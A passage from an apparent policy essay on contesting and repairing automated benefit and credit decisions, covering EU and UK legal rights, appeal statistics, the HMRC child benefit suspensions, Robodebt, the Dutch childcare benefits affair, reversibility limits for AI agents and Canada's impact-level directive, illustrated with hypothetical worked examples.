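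The cleaner needs the third kind, *overruling evidence*, meaning relevant facts that the model did not use. The register's figure for January was accurate, but only her payslips show the fifth payday. The flag may have been justified by the model's data, but it isn't once the payslips are taken into account. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that perfect predictions based on more evidence produce no more errors on average than perfect predictions based on less. In practice, the agency has no model that can use payslips as evidence, so an official has to assess them, and the cleaner has to persuade that official.

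### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are a little more hopeful about counterfactuals, mainly because they ask only for evidence strong enough to trigger a review, not to overturn the decision. By that standard, the cleaner's counterfactual could be quite useful if it led an official to look at her payslips.

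They also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. If a rejected job applicant can show that the model would have selected him had he been white, with everything else unchanged, that alone is a reason to demand that the employer revoke the decision. But the right counterfactual can be hard to find. A model might still reject the applicant if only his race or only his sex were different, but accept him if both were. With three yes-or-no characteristics there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023. An employer who chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out those that reveal discrimination.

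Huang and Grote agree that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find mistakes in the data. Their example is a mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. She would discover the error only if the bank happened to choose a counterfactual about that ratio. It would be simpler to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

They propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The limit matters because repeated questions can reveal the model or other people's data. The limit matters even more in fraud detection. If a higher payroll figure always makes a flag more likely, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to locate the threshold for a flag to the nearest euro within a €1,000 range. The benefits agency could reduce this risk by letting an independent adviser test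 only values that the claimant can document. The cleaner could then try the amounts on her payslips but not search for the threshold.

Huang and Grote assume that the decision is fully automated. If there is a human reviewer, the cleaner also has to find out how the reviewer interpreted the score.

### Rights under EU and UK law

Whether she is entitled to any of this depends partly on how much reviewer 17 contributed.

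| Law | When it applies | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Whenever an organisation processes someone's personal data | A copy of the data and, for automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved" | The right to the logic is clear only for automated decisions |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Human intervention, a chance to respond and a right to contest | Real human involvement takes a decision outside it |
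| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with significant effects based on the output of most high-risk systems, even if a person decides | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No right to a reversal and no deadline |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a right to contest | The same as for Article 22 |

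The cleaner can get her payroll data under Article 15 in any case. To claim the rights that come with an automated decision, she would have to argue that the agency "draws strongly" on the score, the test in the EU court's SCHUFA ruling (*OQ v Land Hessen*). The best evidence would be how often reviewers follow the flags, but only the agency knows how often they do.

A benefits agency would usually need a statute to authorise automated decisions. That statute has to provide the right to contest them, which is one of the minimum safeguards under the SCHUFA ruling.

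In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

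That is roughly a counterfactual, so an organisation may be able to satisfy the law with an explanation that seldom proves an error. Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR more broadly. They argue that it already gives people some right to what-if access and to information about how uncertain a decision is, and that standard explanations alone should not count as compliance. Their reading suits the purpose of the right to contest, but the court has not read the law that broadly.

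Article 86 would help the cleaner most, because it applies however little the reviewer did. Its start date is open to argument. Under the AI Act's original timetable, it applied from 2 August 2026, and the duties that lawmakers postponed to December 2027 are in a different chapter. An agency could still argue that the right doesn't apply yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying these are in the postponed chapter.

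In 2025, the UK replaced its general ban on automating significant decisions with an Act that allows most of them to be automated if the required safeguards are in place. The Act keeps stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

The European Commission also proposed to loosen Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that companies could then justify automation by how they had designed their service, without showing that the automation was indispensable. Member states seem to have resisted the change. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that it had apparently disappeared from an early compromise text. The Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October in *Digital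 rulebook* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of that position, also called *Digital Rulebook* (2026), lists many changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, so the existing Article 22 applies for now.

### When an authority may withhold information

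Article 23 of the GDPR lets EU and national lawmakers restrict these rights for purposes such as preventing crime or protecting tax and social security systems. Any restriction must be based in legislation, be necessary and proportionate, and leave the essence of the right intact.

Warthon (2024), in *Restricting access to AI decision-making in the public interest*, examines two reasons governments give for secrecy. One is that people would game the system if they knew how it worked, as the Dutch government argued about SyRI. The other is that answering requests takes too much of officials' time. Warthon accepts that both can be legitimate but insists that the authority must prove them in each case. EU data protection authorities have said that cost to the public budget is not enough by itself.

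Under Warthon's analysis, an authority should also look for a milder option than complete refusal, such as letting a trusted intermediary check the system in confidence. The authority should weigh how sensitive the data are and how badly secrecy would harm the person. Warthon concedes that this test can't determine in advance how much an authority must disclose.

Deciding what to disclose is easier if the agency considers each piece of information separately. The cleaner can't use the two income figures to cheat, because her employer reports one of them and she supplied the other. The exact threshold would help a fraudster but do little for her. The agency could therefore disclose her data in full and show the threshold to the appeals body but not to claimants.

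The burden argument may become more important. According to Lewis Silkin, the Council's position would let an organisation treat requests as excessive if it can show "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many similar requests solely to cause harm. An advice charity that sent 500 identical requests for flagged claimants would have a good purpose, but might first have to defend it.

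In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court rejected a blanket exception for trade secrets. A company that relies on trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This procedure only works if someone in the dispute has the information. Warthon observes that the organisation using a system is legally responsible for answering but often depends on a vendor that has no such legal responsibility, and suggests that the law should oblige vendors directly.

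### What people need in order to contest

Most of these rights belong to an individual acting alone, but people don't usually contest decisions alone. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. Their ability to object depended on others, including front-line officials and third parties who could help them understand the decision. This supports Huang and Grote's argument for providing a case worker. The cleaner might benefit more from a phone number for someone who knows about weekly pay than from a longer explanation.

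In a crowdsourced experiment about loans in the dissertation, explanations and a way to appeal made people see the process as fairer, but there was no evidence that human oversight did. A later study in the dissertation did find a positive effect of human intervention. These results concern how fair a process seems, and an organisation could improve its fairness ratings with an appeal form that never changes a decision.

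For *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Kars Alfrink and colleagues showed 17 civil servants in a large European city a video of an imagined camera car with an AI system that residents could challenge, then interviewed them. The interviews suggested that the city would need to expand its own capacity to develop and run AI responsibly, and to connect such challenges with existing democratic procedures.

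Groups can sometimes win challenges that individuals can't. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists disputes that ended with an organisation abandoning its system. Staff at Stanford got a vaccine allocation algorithm withdrawn within a year, while teachers in Houston needed three years to defeat a system that scored their performance. In Arkansas, a dispute over an algorithm for home care lasted seven years, and one over disability support in Idaho was still going after 14. These disputes attracted attention, so they don't show how often a challenge succeeds.

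### What appeal figures prove

Few people appeal, and those who do often win. KFF, a US health research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for treatment in 2023. These are private insurance plans that the US government funds mainly for older people. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed. The figures cover decisions made with and without AI.

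Together, these percentages mean that at least 9.6% of all refusals did not stand. They don't mean that 81.7% of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. A refusal may also be reversed even though the original decision was reasonable on the evidence available, for example if a doctor left out a test result and supplied it on appeal.

A lawsuit filed against the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023 shows how easily people can overinterpret such figures. Patients' families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, because the company reversed more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, it is still unknown how many of the other 99.8% of refusals were wrong. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to decide coverage.

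The benefits agency could misread its statistics in the opposite direction. Suppose two offices each stop 1,420 payments and receive 120 appeals, 90 of which succeed.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments stopped | 1,420 | 1,420 |
| Appeals | 120 | 120 |
| Successful appeals | 90 | 90 |
| Payments wrongly stopped | 880 | 100 |
| Wrongly stopped and not put right | 790 | 10 |

In both offices, only 8% of claimants appealed, and 75% of the appeals succeeded. Nearly everyone with a good case appealed in Office B, but about nine in ten such people in Office A did not, perhaps because the letter never mentioned the payroll figure. A manager could tell the offices apart by re-examining 100 randomly chosen unappealed stops from each. About 61 would be wrong in Office A and about one in Office B.

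## Reversing decisions and repairing their effects

Once Office A's manager learns that most of its unappealed stops were wrong, the agency has to correct them, and back-payment is only part of that. If the cleaner borrowed to pay her rent in the meantime, the €7,500 the agency owes her won't cover the interest.

An agency may have to undo an output that has not yet taken effect, a decision already in force, or the consequences of that decision.

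| What the agency has to undo | In the cleaner's case | Difficulty | Design measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| An output before it takes effect | The flag on her claim | Takes seconds, and she may never hear of it | Delay before effect, independent stop control, return to an earlier version |
| A decision in force | The stopped payment | Someone must accept the mistake and work out the arrears | Provisional decisions, continued payment during review, recalculation of all affected cases |
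| The consequences | A loan, rent arrears, a suspicion in another authority's files | Largely outside the agency's control, and sometimes impossible | Corrections to every body that received the data, debt relief, compensation |

### Measures before and after a decision takes effect

The cheapest measure is to delay acting on a decision after notifying the person. The agency sent the cleaner's letter on 11 March and withheld her first payment on 16 March, which gave her little time to find her payslips. With 28 days' notice, she could have sent them before she lost any money. A delay only works if the letter contains the disputed figures and someone reads the reply in time.

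A stop control protects people from a fault that affects many cases at once. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a way to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state". For a benefits system, this should mean that payments continue, because claimants go on losing money if the software halts while their payments are suspended. Someone outside the fraud department should be able to use the control, since that department has savings targets that could discourage it from halting the system.

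If an update caused the fault, the agency can go back to the earlier version, provided the vendor has kept it and somebody has practised the switch. Staff still have to withdraw the flags that the faulty version produced and restart any stopped payments separately.

The agency also needs to know whether a reviewer who overrode a flag did so in time to prevent its effect, as Royce Priem points out in a comment on Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a post on an EU online forum. An override on 10 March would have saved the cleaner's first payment, but one on 20 March would have been too late. The agency could not distinguish these cases from a log that records only "override".

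Once a decision is in force, it matters a great deal what happens if no one reviews it. The agency could make each suspension provisional, so that it lapses after 28 days unless a second official confirms it on new evidence. If a backlog delays reviews, payments then resume and the agency bears the cost, whereas an open-ended suspension would leave claimants without their money until the agency reviewed their cases.

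The agency should also look for other people harmed by the same fault. It flagged 2,280 weekly-paid claimants whose claims were correct. If reviewers wrongly stopped payment for 20% of them, the careful office's error rate, 456 people lost money, many probably for the same reason as the cleaner. If only 8% of those people appealed, the agency would hear from about 36. It can look for the rest by using its decision records to compare income over a longer period for every weekly-paid claimant whose payment it stopped, and restart payments where the discrepancy disappears. The recalculation may also identify people who gained from the fault. The agency should decide beforehand not to pursue them, so that claimants have no reason to fear corrections.

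Finally, the agency has to correct what it told others. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to inform every recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This is much easier if the software has recorded the recipients from the start. The agency should also correct the outcome in its own training data, or the next model will learn from the cleaner's file that a fifth payday indicates a wrong claim.

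### Reversibility in Article 7 of the AI Act

The most direct reference to reversibility in EU law is in Article 7 of the AI Act, which lets the European Commission add new uses to the list of high-risk systems. Among other criteria, the Commission must consider how far the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available. For this purpose, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily corrigible or reversible.

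Without this exclusion, a vendor could argue that a system for stopping benefits is low-risk because the agency can always pay people back. But Article 7 only guides the Commission in classifying systems, and doesn't require an agency to make any outcome easier to undo. As in UNESCO's Recommendation, reversibility only helps to decide where stricter rules apply. Article 7 also changes nothing for the benefits agency, since the list already covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits.

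### Check first or stop first

The most expensive of these choices is whether to keep paying claimants during a check. Suppose the agency's flagged claimants receive an average of €900 a month and a check takes two months.

Stop first: 4,400 correct claims × €900 × 2 = €7.92 million withheld from people entitled to it

Check first: 600 wrong claims × €900 × 2 = €1.08 million at risk

The calculation assumes that correct and wrong claims average the same amount, that every check takes the full two months and reaches the right answer, and that people with wrong claims are entitled to nothing. It also assumes that the agency recovers none of the €1.08 million and that continued payments do not lead to more cheating. Assuming no entitlement and no recovery exaggerates the cost of checking first. If the typical wrong claim were too high by only a fifth, the amount at risk would be €216,000.

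But the two sums are not directly comparable. The agency eventually pays the €7.92 million, whereas it may never see the €1.08 million again. It therefore has to judge how much harm a two-month delay does. Let *h* be the harm, in euros, of withholding one euro for two months, and *u* the share of wrong payments that the agency never recovers. Stopping first is better only if

4,400 × *h* < 600 × *u*

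If the agency recovers nothing, *h* must be below about 14 cents. For a claimant with savings, the harm may be a cent or two of lost interest. For a claimant who takes out an expensive loan or falls behind on the rent, it could be more than a euro. People on means-tested benefits seldom have much saved, so an average of 14 cents looks low.

Stopping payments first can be better than checking first if the flags are accurate enough. The 2,000 highest scores include 400 wrong claims, a precision of 20%. If each euro wrongly withheld does 20 cents of harm, stopping first does €576,000 of harm in this group, while checking first costs €720,000. This advantage disappears if the agency can recover a fifth of the wrong payments. If a withheld euro is as bad as a lost one, stopping first is better only when more than half of the flags are right.

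Cutting the check from two months to two weeks would reduce both costs by more than three-quarters, whichever policy the agency chose.

### Child benefit and UK travel data

In 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, suspended child benefit payments before checking whether families were still eligible. Comparing the money wrongly withheld with the money saved favoured this approach in the pilot but not in the full scheme. HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. To find those who had moved abroad without telling it, HMRC had the Home Office match claimants against airline data. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2026) describes a 2024 pilot in which HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 claimants and found that 61% were ineligible. If eligible and ineligible families received similar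 amounts, HMRC withheld about 64p from eligible families for every pound it kept from ineligible ones. HMRC took the high ineligibility rate as support for suspending payments immediately.

HMRC then changed the process. In the pilot, experienced staff had first searched payroll tax records for signs that a claimant still worked in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC had only temporary staff, considered the search too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. The Home Office's search now covered five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only later. Many claimants also received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, although HMRC had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible families. By the end of October, it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

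The airline data recorded people's intention to travel, whether or not they went. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Other people flew out of Northern Ireland and came home overland through Ireland, so the data showed them leaving but not returning. HMRC's chief executive told Parliament in a letter that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants under investigation were eligible (Marks, 2026).

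By late July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible. On the same simple comparison as before, it had withheld about £1.55 from eligible families for every pound it withheld from ineligible ones. If HMRC had kept the payroll check at the start, the ratio would have been roughly one to one, because a simplified version of the check later cleared 5,327 claimants. Some of the 9,300 may also be eligible, since HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply. Its count of ineligible claimants had fallen from 9,600 in February, as some of them asked it to reconsider.

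HMRC reversed the suspensions fairly quickly. Within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, it was restarting payments automatically and letting people confirm their eligibility by phone. It backdated the payments, and by the end of December it had closed 93% of the eligible cases. But it could not tell the auditors how long the average family had waited. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, and it pointed to this low figure when the auditors asked about claimants' experience. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated, so the figure does not show that the other 14,000 or so suffered no harm.

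Since March 2026, HMRC has checked before suspending payment, giving claimants a month to reply. Child benefit is £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further one, so four more weeks of payments to 9,300 ineligible families would cost about £1.0 million if each had one child, or £1.7 million if each had two. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, so nearly all of that must have come from ending ineligible claims rather than from suspending them a month earlier. The exercise is now routine, and of about 650 cases closed under the new process by late July, almost half were ineligible.

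### Robodebt

HMRC had to restart payments, which is easier than returning money already collected. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, demanded money from welfare recipients because of an arithmetical mistake. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

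A hypothetical shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the other half. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

| Per fortnight on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | (1,000 − 150) × 0.5 = A$425 |
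| Benefit due | A$600 | A$175 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,525 |

The worker reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but people often claim benefit because their income has changed. The benefits agency made a related mistake with the cleaner when it estimated her usual pay from one month that had an extra payday.

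In a 2026 opinion article, former UNESCO official Ramos and former Slovenian minister Stojmenova Duh write that the Robodebt scheme pursued 433,000 people for A$1.7 billion. The government later refunded or cancelled debts. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* values the 2020 settlement at A$1.8 billion, evidently mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the settlement payments made in 2022 at only about A$112 million.

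Compensation for the harm itself is taking much longer. The Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it. That is an average of A$3,800 each. Claimants who accept a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, but those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, about nine years after the scheme ended. Administration may cost up to A$60 million, or roughly A$1 for every A$8 of compensation.

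The agency can use its files to refund a false debt, but they don't show who lost sleep or lost a job because of it, so victims had to come forward. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that anyone who did not register by 6 March 2026 would get no compensation, though the administrators accepted late registrations until mid-May. People who had moved, or who no longer opened letters from the government, could easily have missed the notice.

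Repair payments can also cause new problems if a lump sum counts as income or a government office seizes part of it for another debt. In *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the Department of Social Services announced exemptions from tax, debt recovery and income tests, though the income tax exemption still needs legislation. The benefits agency should also ensure that €7,500 in arrears doesn't push the cleaner over its savings limit.

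Some damage cannot be repaired. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh recount mothers' testimony that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The most expensive attempt to repair the effects of wrong decisions is in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded that they repay years of benefits. Under the repair scheme described in Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), a Dutch government announcement, each recognised victim gets the wrongly collected money back and at least €30,000 in total compensation. The government has also dealt with victims' debts and pays for legal help. About 69,000 people applied, and by the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims.

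According to the state secretary's answers to parliament, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, with €11.6 billion made available in total. Only about €1.7 billion of the €6.9 billion was compensation under the minimum payment and the main assessment. The average parent received €40,400 after that assessment, but the operation had cost nearly €158,000 per recognised parent. The difference includes help for children, debt repayment and support from municipalities, as well as bureaucracy. A government that budgets only for payments to victims will therefore set aside far too little.

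The scheme made mistakes of its own. A quick first test failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later accepted, about a third of all recognised victims. Parents who had waited too long went to court, and judges set the repair agency 17,937 deadlines. It missed 14,083 of them. At the end of 2025, 8,703 objections were still open.

Losses such as a house or a job take the longest to repair. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that about 19,000 parents had claimed compensation for such further damage by March 2026, and 3,300 had received it. Around 9,000 were waiting for a committee that assesses each person's actual loss and would have needed another 15 years to reach them all. The government asked them to switch to one of two routes that pay standard amounts for each kind of loss.

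Most parents chose the route run by a foundation, which interviews each of them about what happened. According to IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*, the wait there is 180 days, compared with 45 on the government's digital route, and the state secretary has told the foundation to raise its monthly target from 300 files to 675 to shorten the queue. The popularity of the slower route suggests that many victims want to be heard as well as paid, which makes repair hard to speed up without losing part of its value.

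The government aimed to finish financial repair by the end of 2027. The state secretary told parliament in a letter of 12 October that this target was under pressure (1848.nl, *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade*, 2026). Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reports that the government is not expected to meet it.

A ruling of 25 November 2026 shows how one wrong debt leads to others. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* describes a mother from whom the tax authority reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 over eight benefit years. Part of this was correct. The authority also deducted the debts from her rent and healthcare benefits. A wage seizure that began in 2017 left her with €1,359 a month from a gross wage of about €3,718, and lasted until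 2022. She said she lost her home twice, which the state did not dispute. She eventually received €197,092 and said all of it went on debts.

The court held that the state is also liable to her three children, since it could have foreseen the damage to the whole family. The children had already received €6,000 to €8,000 each, but the court regarded this as general support, not compensation for their actual losses. It called the family's case exceptional, so other children cannot simply rely on the ruling. The case does suggest a useful design rule that an agency should not deduct a disputed debt from someone's other benefits.

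Some families also lost their children to state care. A court can end a placement, but it can't restore the years a family spent apart. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh put the number at more than 2,000 children, though this figure doesn't establish how many would have stayed at home without the debts. The government letter *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (1848.nl, September 2026) reports on measures for these young people.

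### Systems that act

A decision-support system leaves at least some time for a reviewer to step in before its output takes effect, but an agent that suspends payments itself does not, unless its designers build in a pause for review.

In April 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to run half of its government services on AI agents within two years. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh quote the government's description of AI as an "executive partner" that works without human intervention, and they call the plan reckless. They argue that an agent can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, that a long chain of automated steps makes it hard to see where a mistake began, and that citizens end up proving their innocence to machines. They also object to the government's plan to judge ministries by how fast they adopt AI.

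Their argument about scale needs some qualification. They contrast an agent with a caseworker, whose mistake hurts one person. But HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff, not software, had decided on each suspension, and over 14,000 eligible claimants still lost payments for a time. The harm spread because many officials applied the same faulty process. Agents make it cheaper and faster to apply such a process widely, but officials can do it too. The share of services that agents run is also a poor measure of the danger, because a mistake in renewing a residence permit can do much more harm than one in renewing a parking permit.

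A designer can decide what an agent may do alone by asking how each action could be undone.

| Agent's action at the benefits agency | Can the agency undo it? | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter | Yes, by deleting it | None beyond a log |
| Restart a payment | Mostly, though recovering money is hard | Allow it up to a fixed amount |
| Suspend a payment | Fully only before the payment is due | 28 days' notice and an official's approval |
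| Tell another authority that it suspects fraud | No, because someone may already have acted on it | An official decides |

Programmers can write a matching action to cancel each action an agent may take. Restarting a payment only partly cancels a suspension, because the agency also has to pay the arrears, withdraw the suspension letter and notify everyone it told about the suspension. If the agent took several steps, the software should usually undo them in reverse order, and the agency should test this before launch.

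Capping the number of actions limits the harm from unforeseen faults. When HMRC restarted its checks in March 2026, it opened only 50 enquiries a week at first and had a separate team review its handling of every case. At that rate, a fault that took two weeks to notice could affect at most 100 families. In the busiest week of the first rollout, HMRC had opened 5,240 enquiries.

Agents could also make repair faster. An agent with good records could recalculate every weekly-paid claim overnight, a job that might take officials months. This is a reason to give it more freedom to restore payments than to stop them. A mistaken restoration can still harm the claimant, who may later face a debt, so the agency should agree not to reclaim money that its own software paid by mistake.

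### Objections to reversibility

One objection to reversibility is its cost. The agency has to store old versions and keep paying people during checks. It may also have to retain its old screening team in case the model fails, and the team's wages will look wasteful if the model works.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the choice of whether to develop wild land to explain why it may be worth paying to keep an option open. An owner who waits can still build later, but one who builds can't restore the land. If the owner expects to learn more about the land's value, comparing only the costs and benefits expected today undervalues waiting, because it leaves out the chance to act on the new knowledge. This is true even if the owner doesn't mind risk.

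Suppose the agency's model has an even chance of working. The agency gains €1 million if it works and loses €800,000 if it fails after the old team has gone, so the expected gain from dismissing the team now is €100,000. Keeping the team for a trial year costs €200,000 but lets the agency switch back before a failure costs anything more.

| | Model works | Model fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
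| Dismiss the team now | +€1,000,000 | −€800,000 | +€100,000 |
| Keep the team for a year | +€800,000 | −€200,000 | +€300,000 |

With these figures, keeping the team is worth the cost if the chance of failure is above 25%. An agency that is nearly certain its model works should save the money. The option is also worthless to an agency that never measures whether the model works, because it would never learn that it should switch back.

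Continuing payments during checks could also encourage fraud, since more people may make false claims if they learn that one earns at least two months' money. How serious this is depends on *h*. If a two-month delay does 20 cents of harm per euro, stopping payments first causes about €1.58 million of harm, against €1.08 million at risk from checking first. An extra 280 wrong claims among those flagged, a 47% increase, would eliminate that difference. If a withheld euro is as bad as a lost one, it would take 3,800 more.

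The agency can reduce this risk without suspending everyone. It could hold a payment at once when it has specific evidence that the money would disappear, for example if someone has used a forged identity or changed the bank details on several claims to the same new account. It would keep paying people whose income figures merely disagree. However, honest people who made a mistake could each end up owing €1,800 if payments continue. The agency could let them choose full or reduced payment during the check and repay any excess slowly.

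The last objection, a strong one, is that decisions have to become final at some point so that people can plan their lives. The people affected by a decision have as much reason to raise it as the agency does. Robodebt reopened old benefit payments, and the Dutch tax authority reclaimed money that parents had long since spent on childcare. HMRC is now considering a longer search period for its travel data, though it also proposes steps to avoid investigating people again over the same absence.

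Different time limits for paying and reclaiming money would meet much of this objection. The agency could reopen a decision at any time to pay someone what it owes them, but would have only two years to reclaim money from a person who did not deceive it.

Time limits don't help when a third person has relied on the decision. If an employer's software wrongly rejects an applicant and somebody else gets the job, the employer can't fairly dismiss the new employee to correct the mistake. It can offer the applicant money or the next vacancy, but it can consider the applicant for the original job only if it discovers the error before signing a contract with someone else.

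## Government rules that match safeguards to impact

A city that wrongly refuses a parking permit can issue it the next day, but a benefits agency that wrongly stops somebody's income may cause debts that it can't undo. Requiring the same outside review and senior approval for both would be wasteful. Several governments therefore grade systems by their possible impact and set stricter requirements for the higher grades.

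Canada uses a points score to match safeguards to impact, and publishes the arithmetic so outsiders can check whether the grades make sense. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019 and binds federal departments, though it is an internal government rule, not an act of parliament. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive covers systems that replace or assist an official's judgement in an administrative decision, including those that only supply a score or a summary. It lists launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an example of such a decision. If the benefits agency were a Canadian department, the directive would cover its model however carefully reviewers checked the flags, whereas careful human review can take a system outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

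### Canada's four levels

The Government of Canada last amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the changes were meant to increase transparency, make senior officials more accountable and improve testing and monitoring. The requirements below come from the government's earlier draft of the amendment, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The adopted version numbers some sections differently, so details may have changed too.

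| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely impact | Little or none, easily reversible, brief | Moderate, likely reversible, short-term | High, difficult to reverse, potentially ongoing | Very high, irreversible, perpetual |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | In plain language, wherever people use the service | As Level I | Also directs people to the general explanation | As Level III |
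| Explanation | A general account of the system online | Also gives each person the reasons for a refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Human decision | Not required, but staff can override the system | As Level I | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

An assistant deputy minister is the senior official responsible for a programme, a deputy head runs a whole department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers.

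Later documents agree with most of this. The Government of Canada's guide to peer review gives the same numbers of experts and adds that Level IV needs two independent reports. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for AI agents, also describes a human making the final decision at the top two levels, although it cites the 2023 text. It suggests that the directive could extend to agents. The approval row is less certain, because Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from a company that helps departments comply, lists deputy ministers as approvers for both Level II and Level III systems.

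The requirement to explain decisions would help the cleaner most. From Level II upwards, a department that refuses a benefit must tell the person which main factors led to the system's output and how officials used that output. She would learn that the payroll figure had raised her score and that reviewer 17 had relied on that score. The rule applies even if a person made the decision, so she wouldn't first have to prove that the reviewer had played too small a part in it.

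The draft strengthens the requirements for the lowest impact level. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a Level I system needed neither a notice nor a senior official's approval. The draft also requires departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and overrides, and to use these records to correct the system. But it removes the 2023 requirement to release government-owned source code, which had exceptions for secret data.

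### Scoring the benefits agency

A department determines a system's impact level by filling in a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The tool, updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The department answers them at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publishes the second set of results.

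Suppose the benefits agency scores as follows.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 31 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 95 |

The agency's raw score is 95 out of 169, or 56%. Level I ends at 25%, Level II at 50% and Level III at 75%, so the agency is at Level III and a person must make each final decision.

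Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing about the risks, including whether it has consulted the people affected, whether it keeps an audit trail and how people can challenge a decision. If the department earns at least 80% of these points, which means 62 or more, it may deduct 15% from its raw score.

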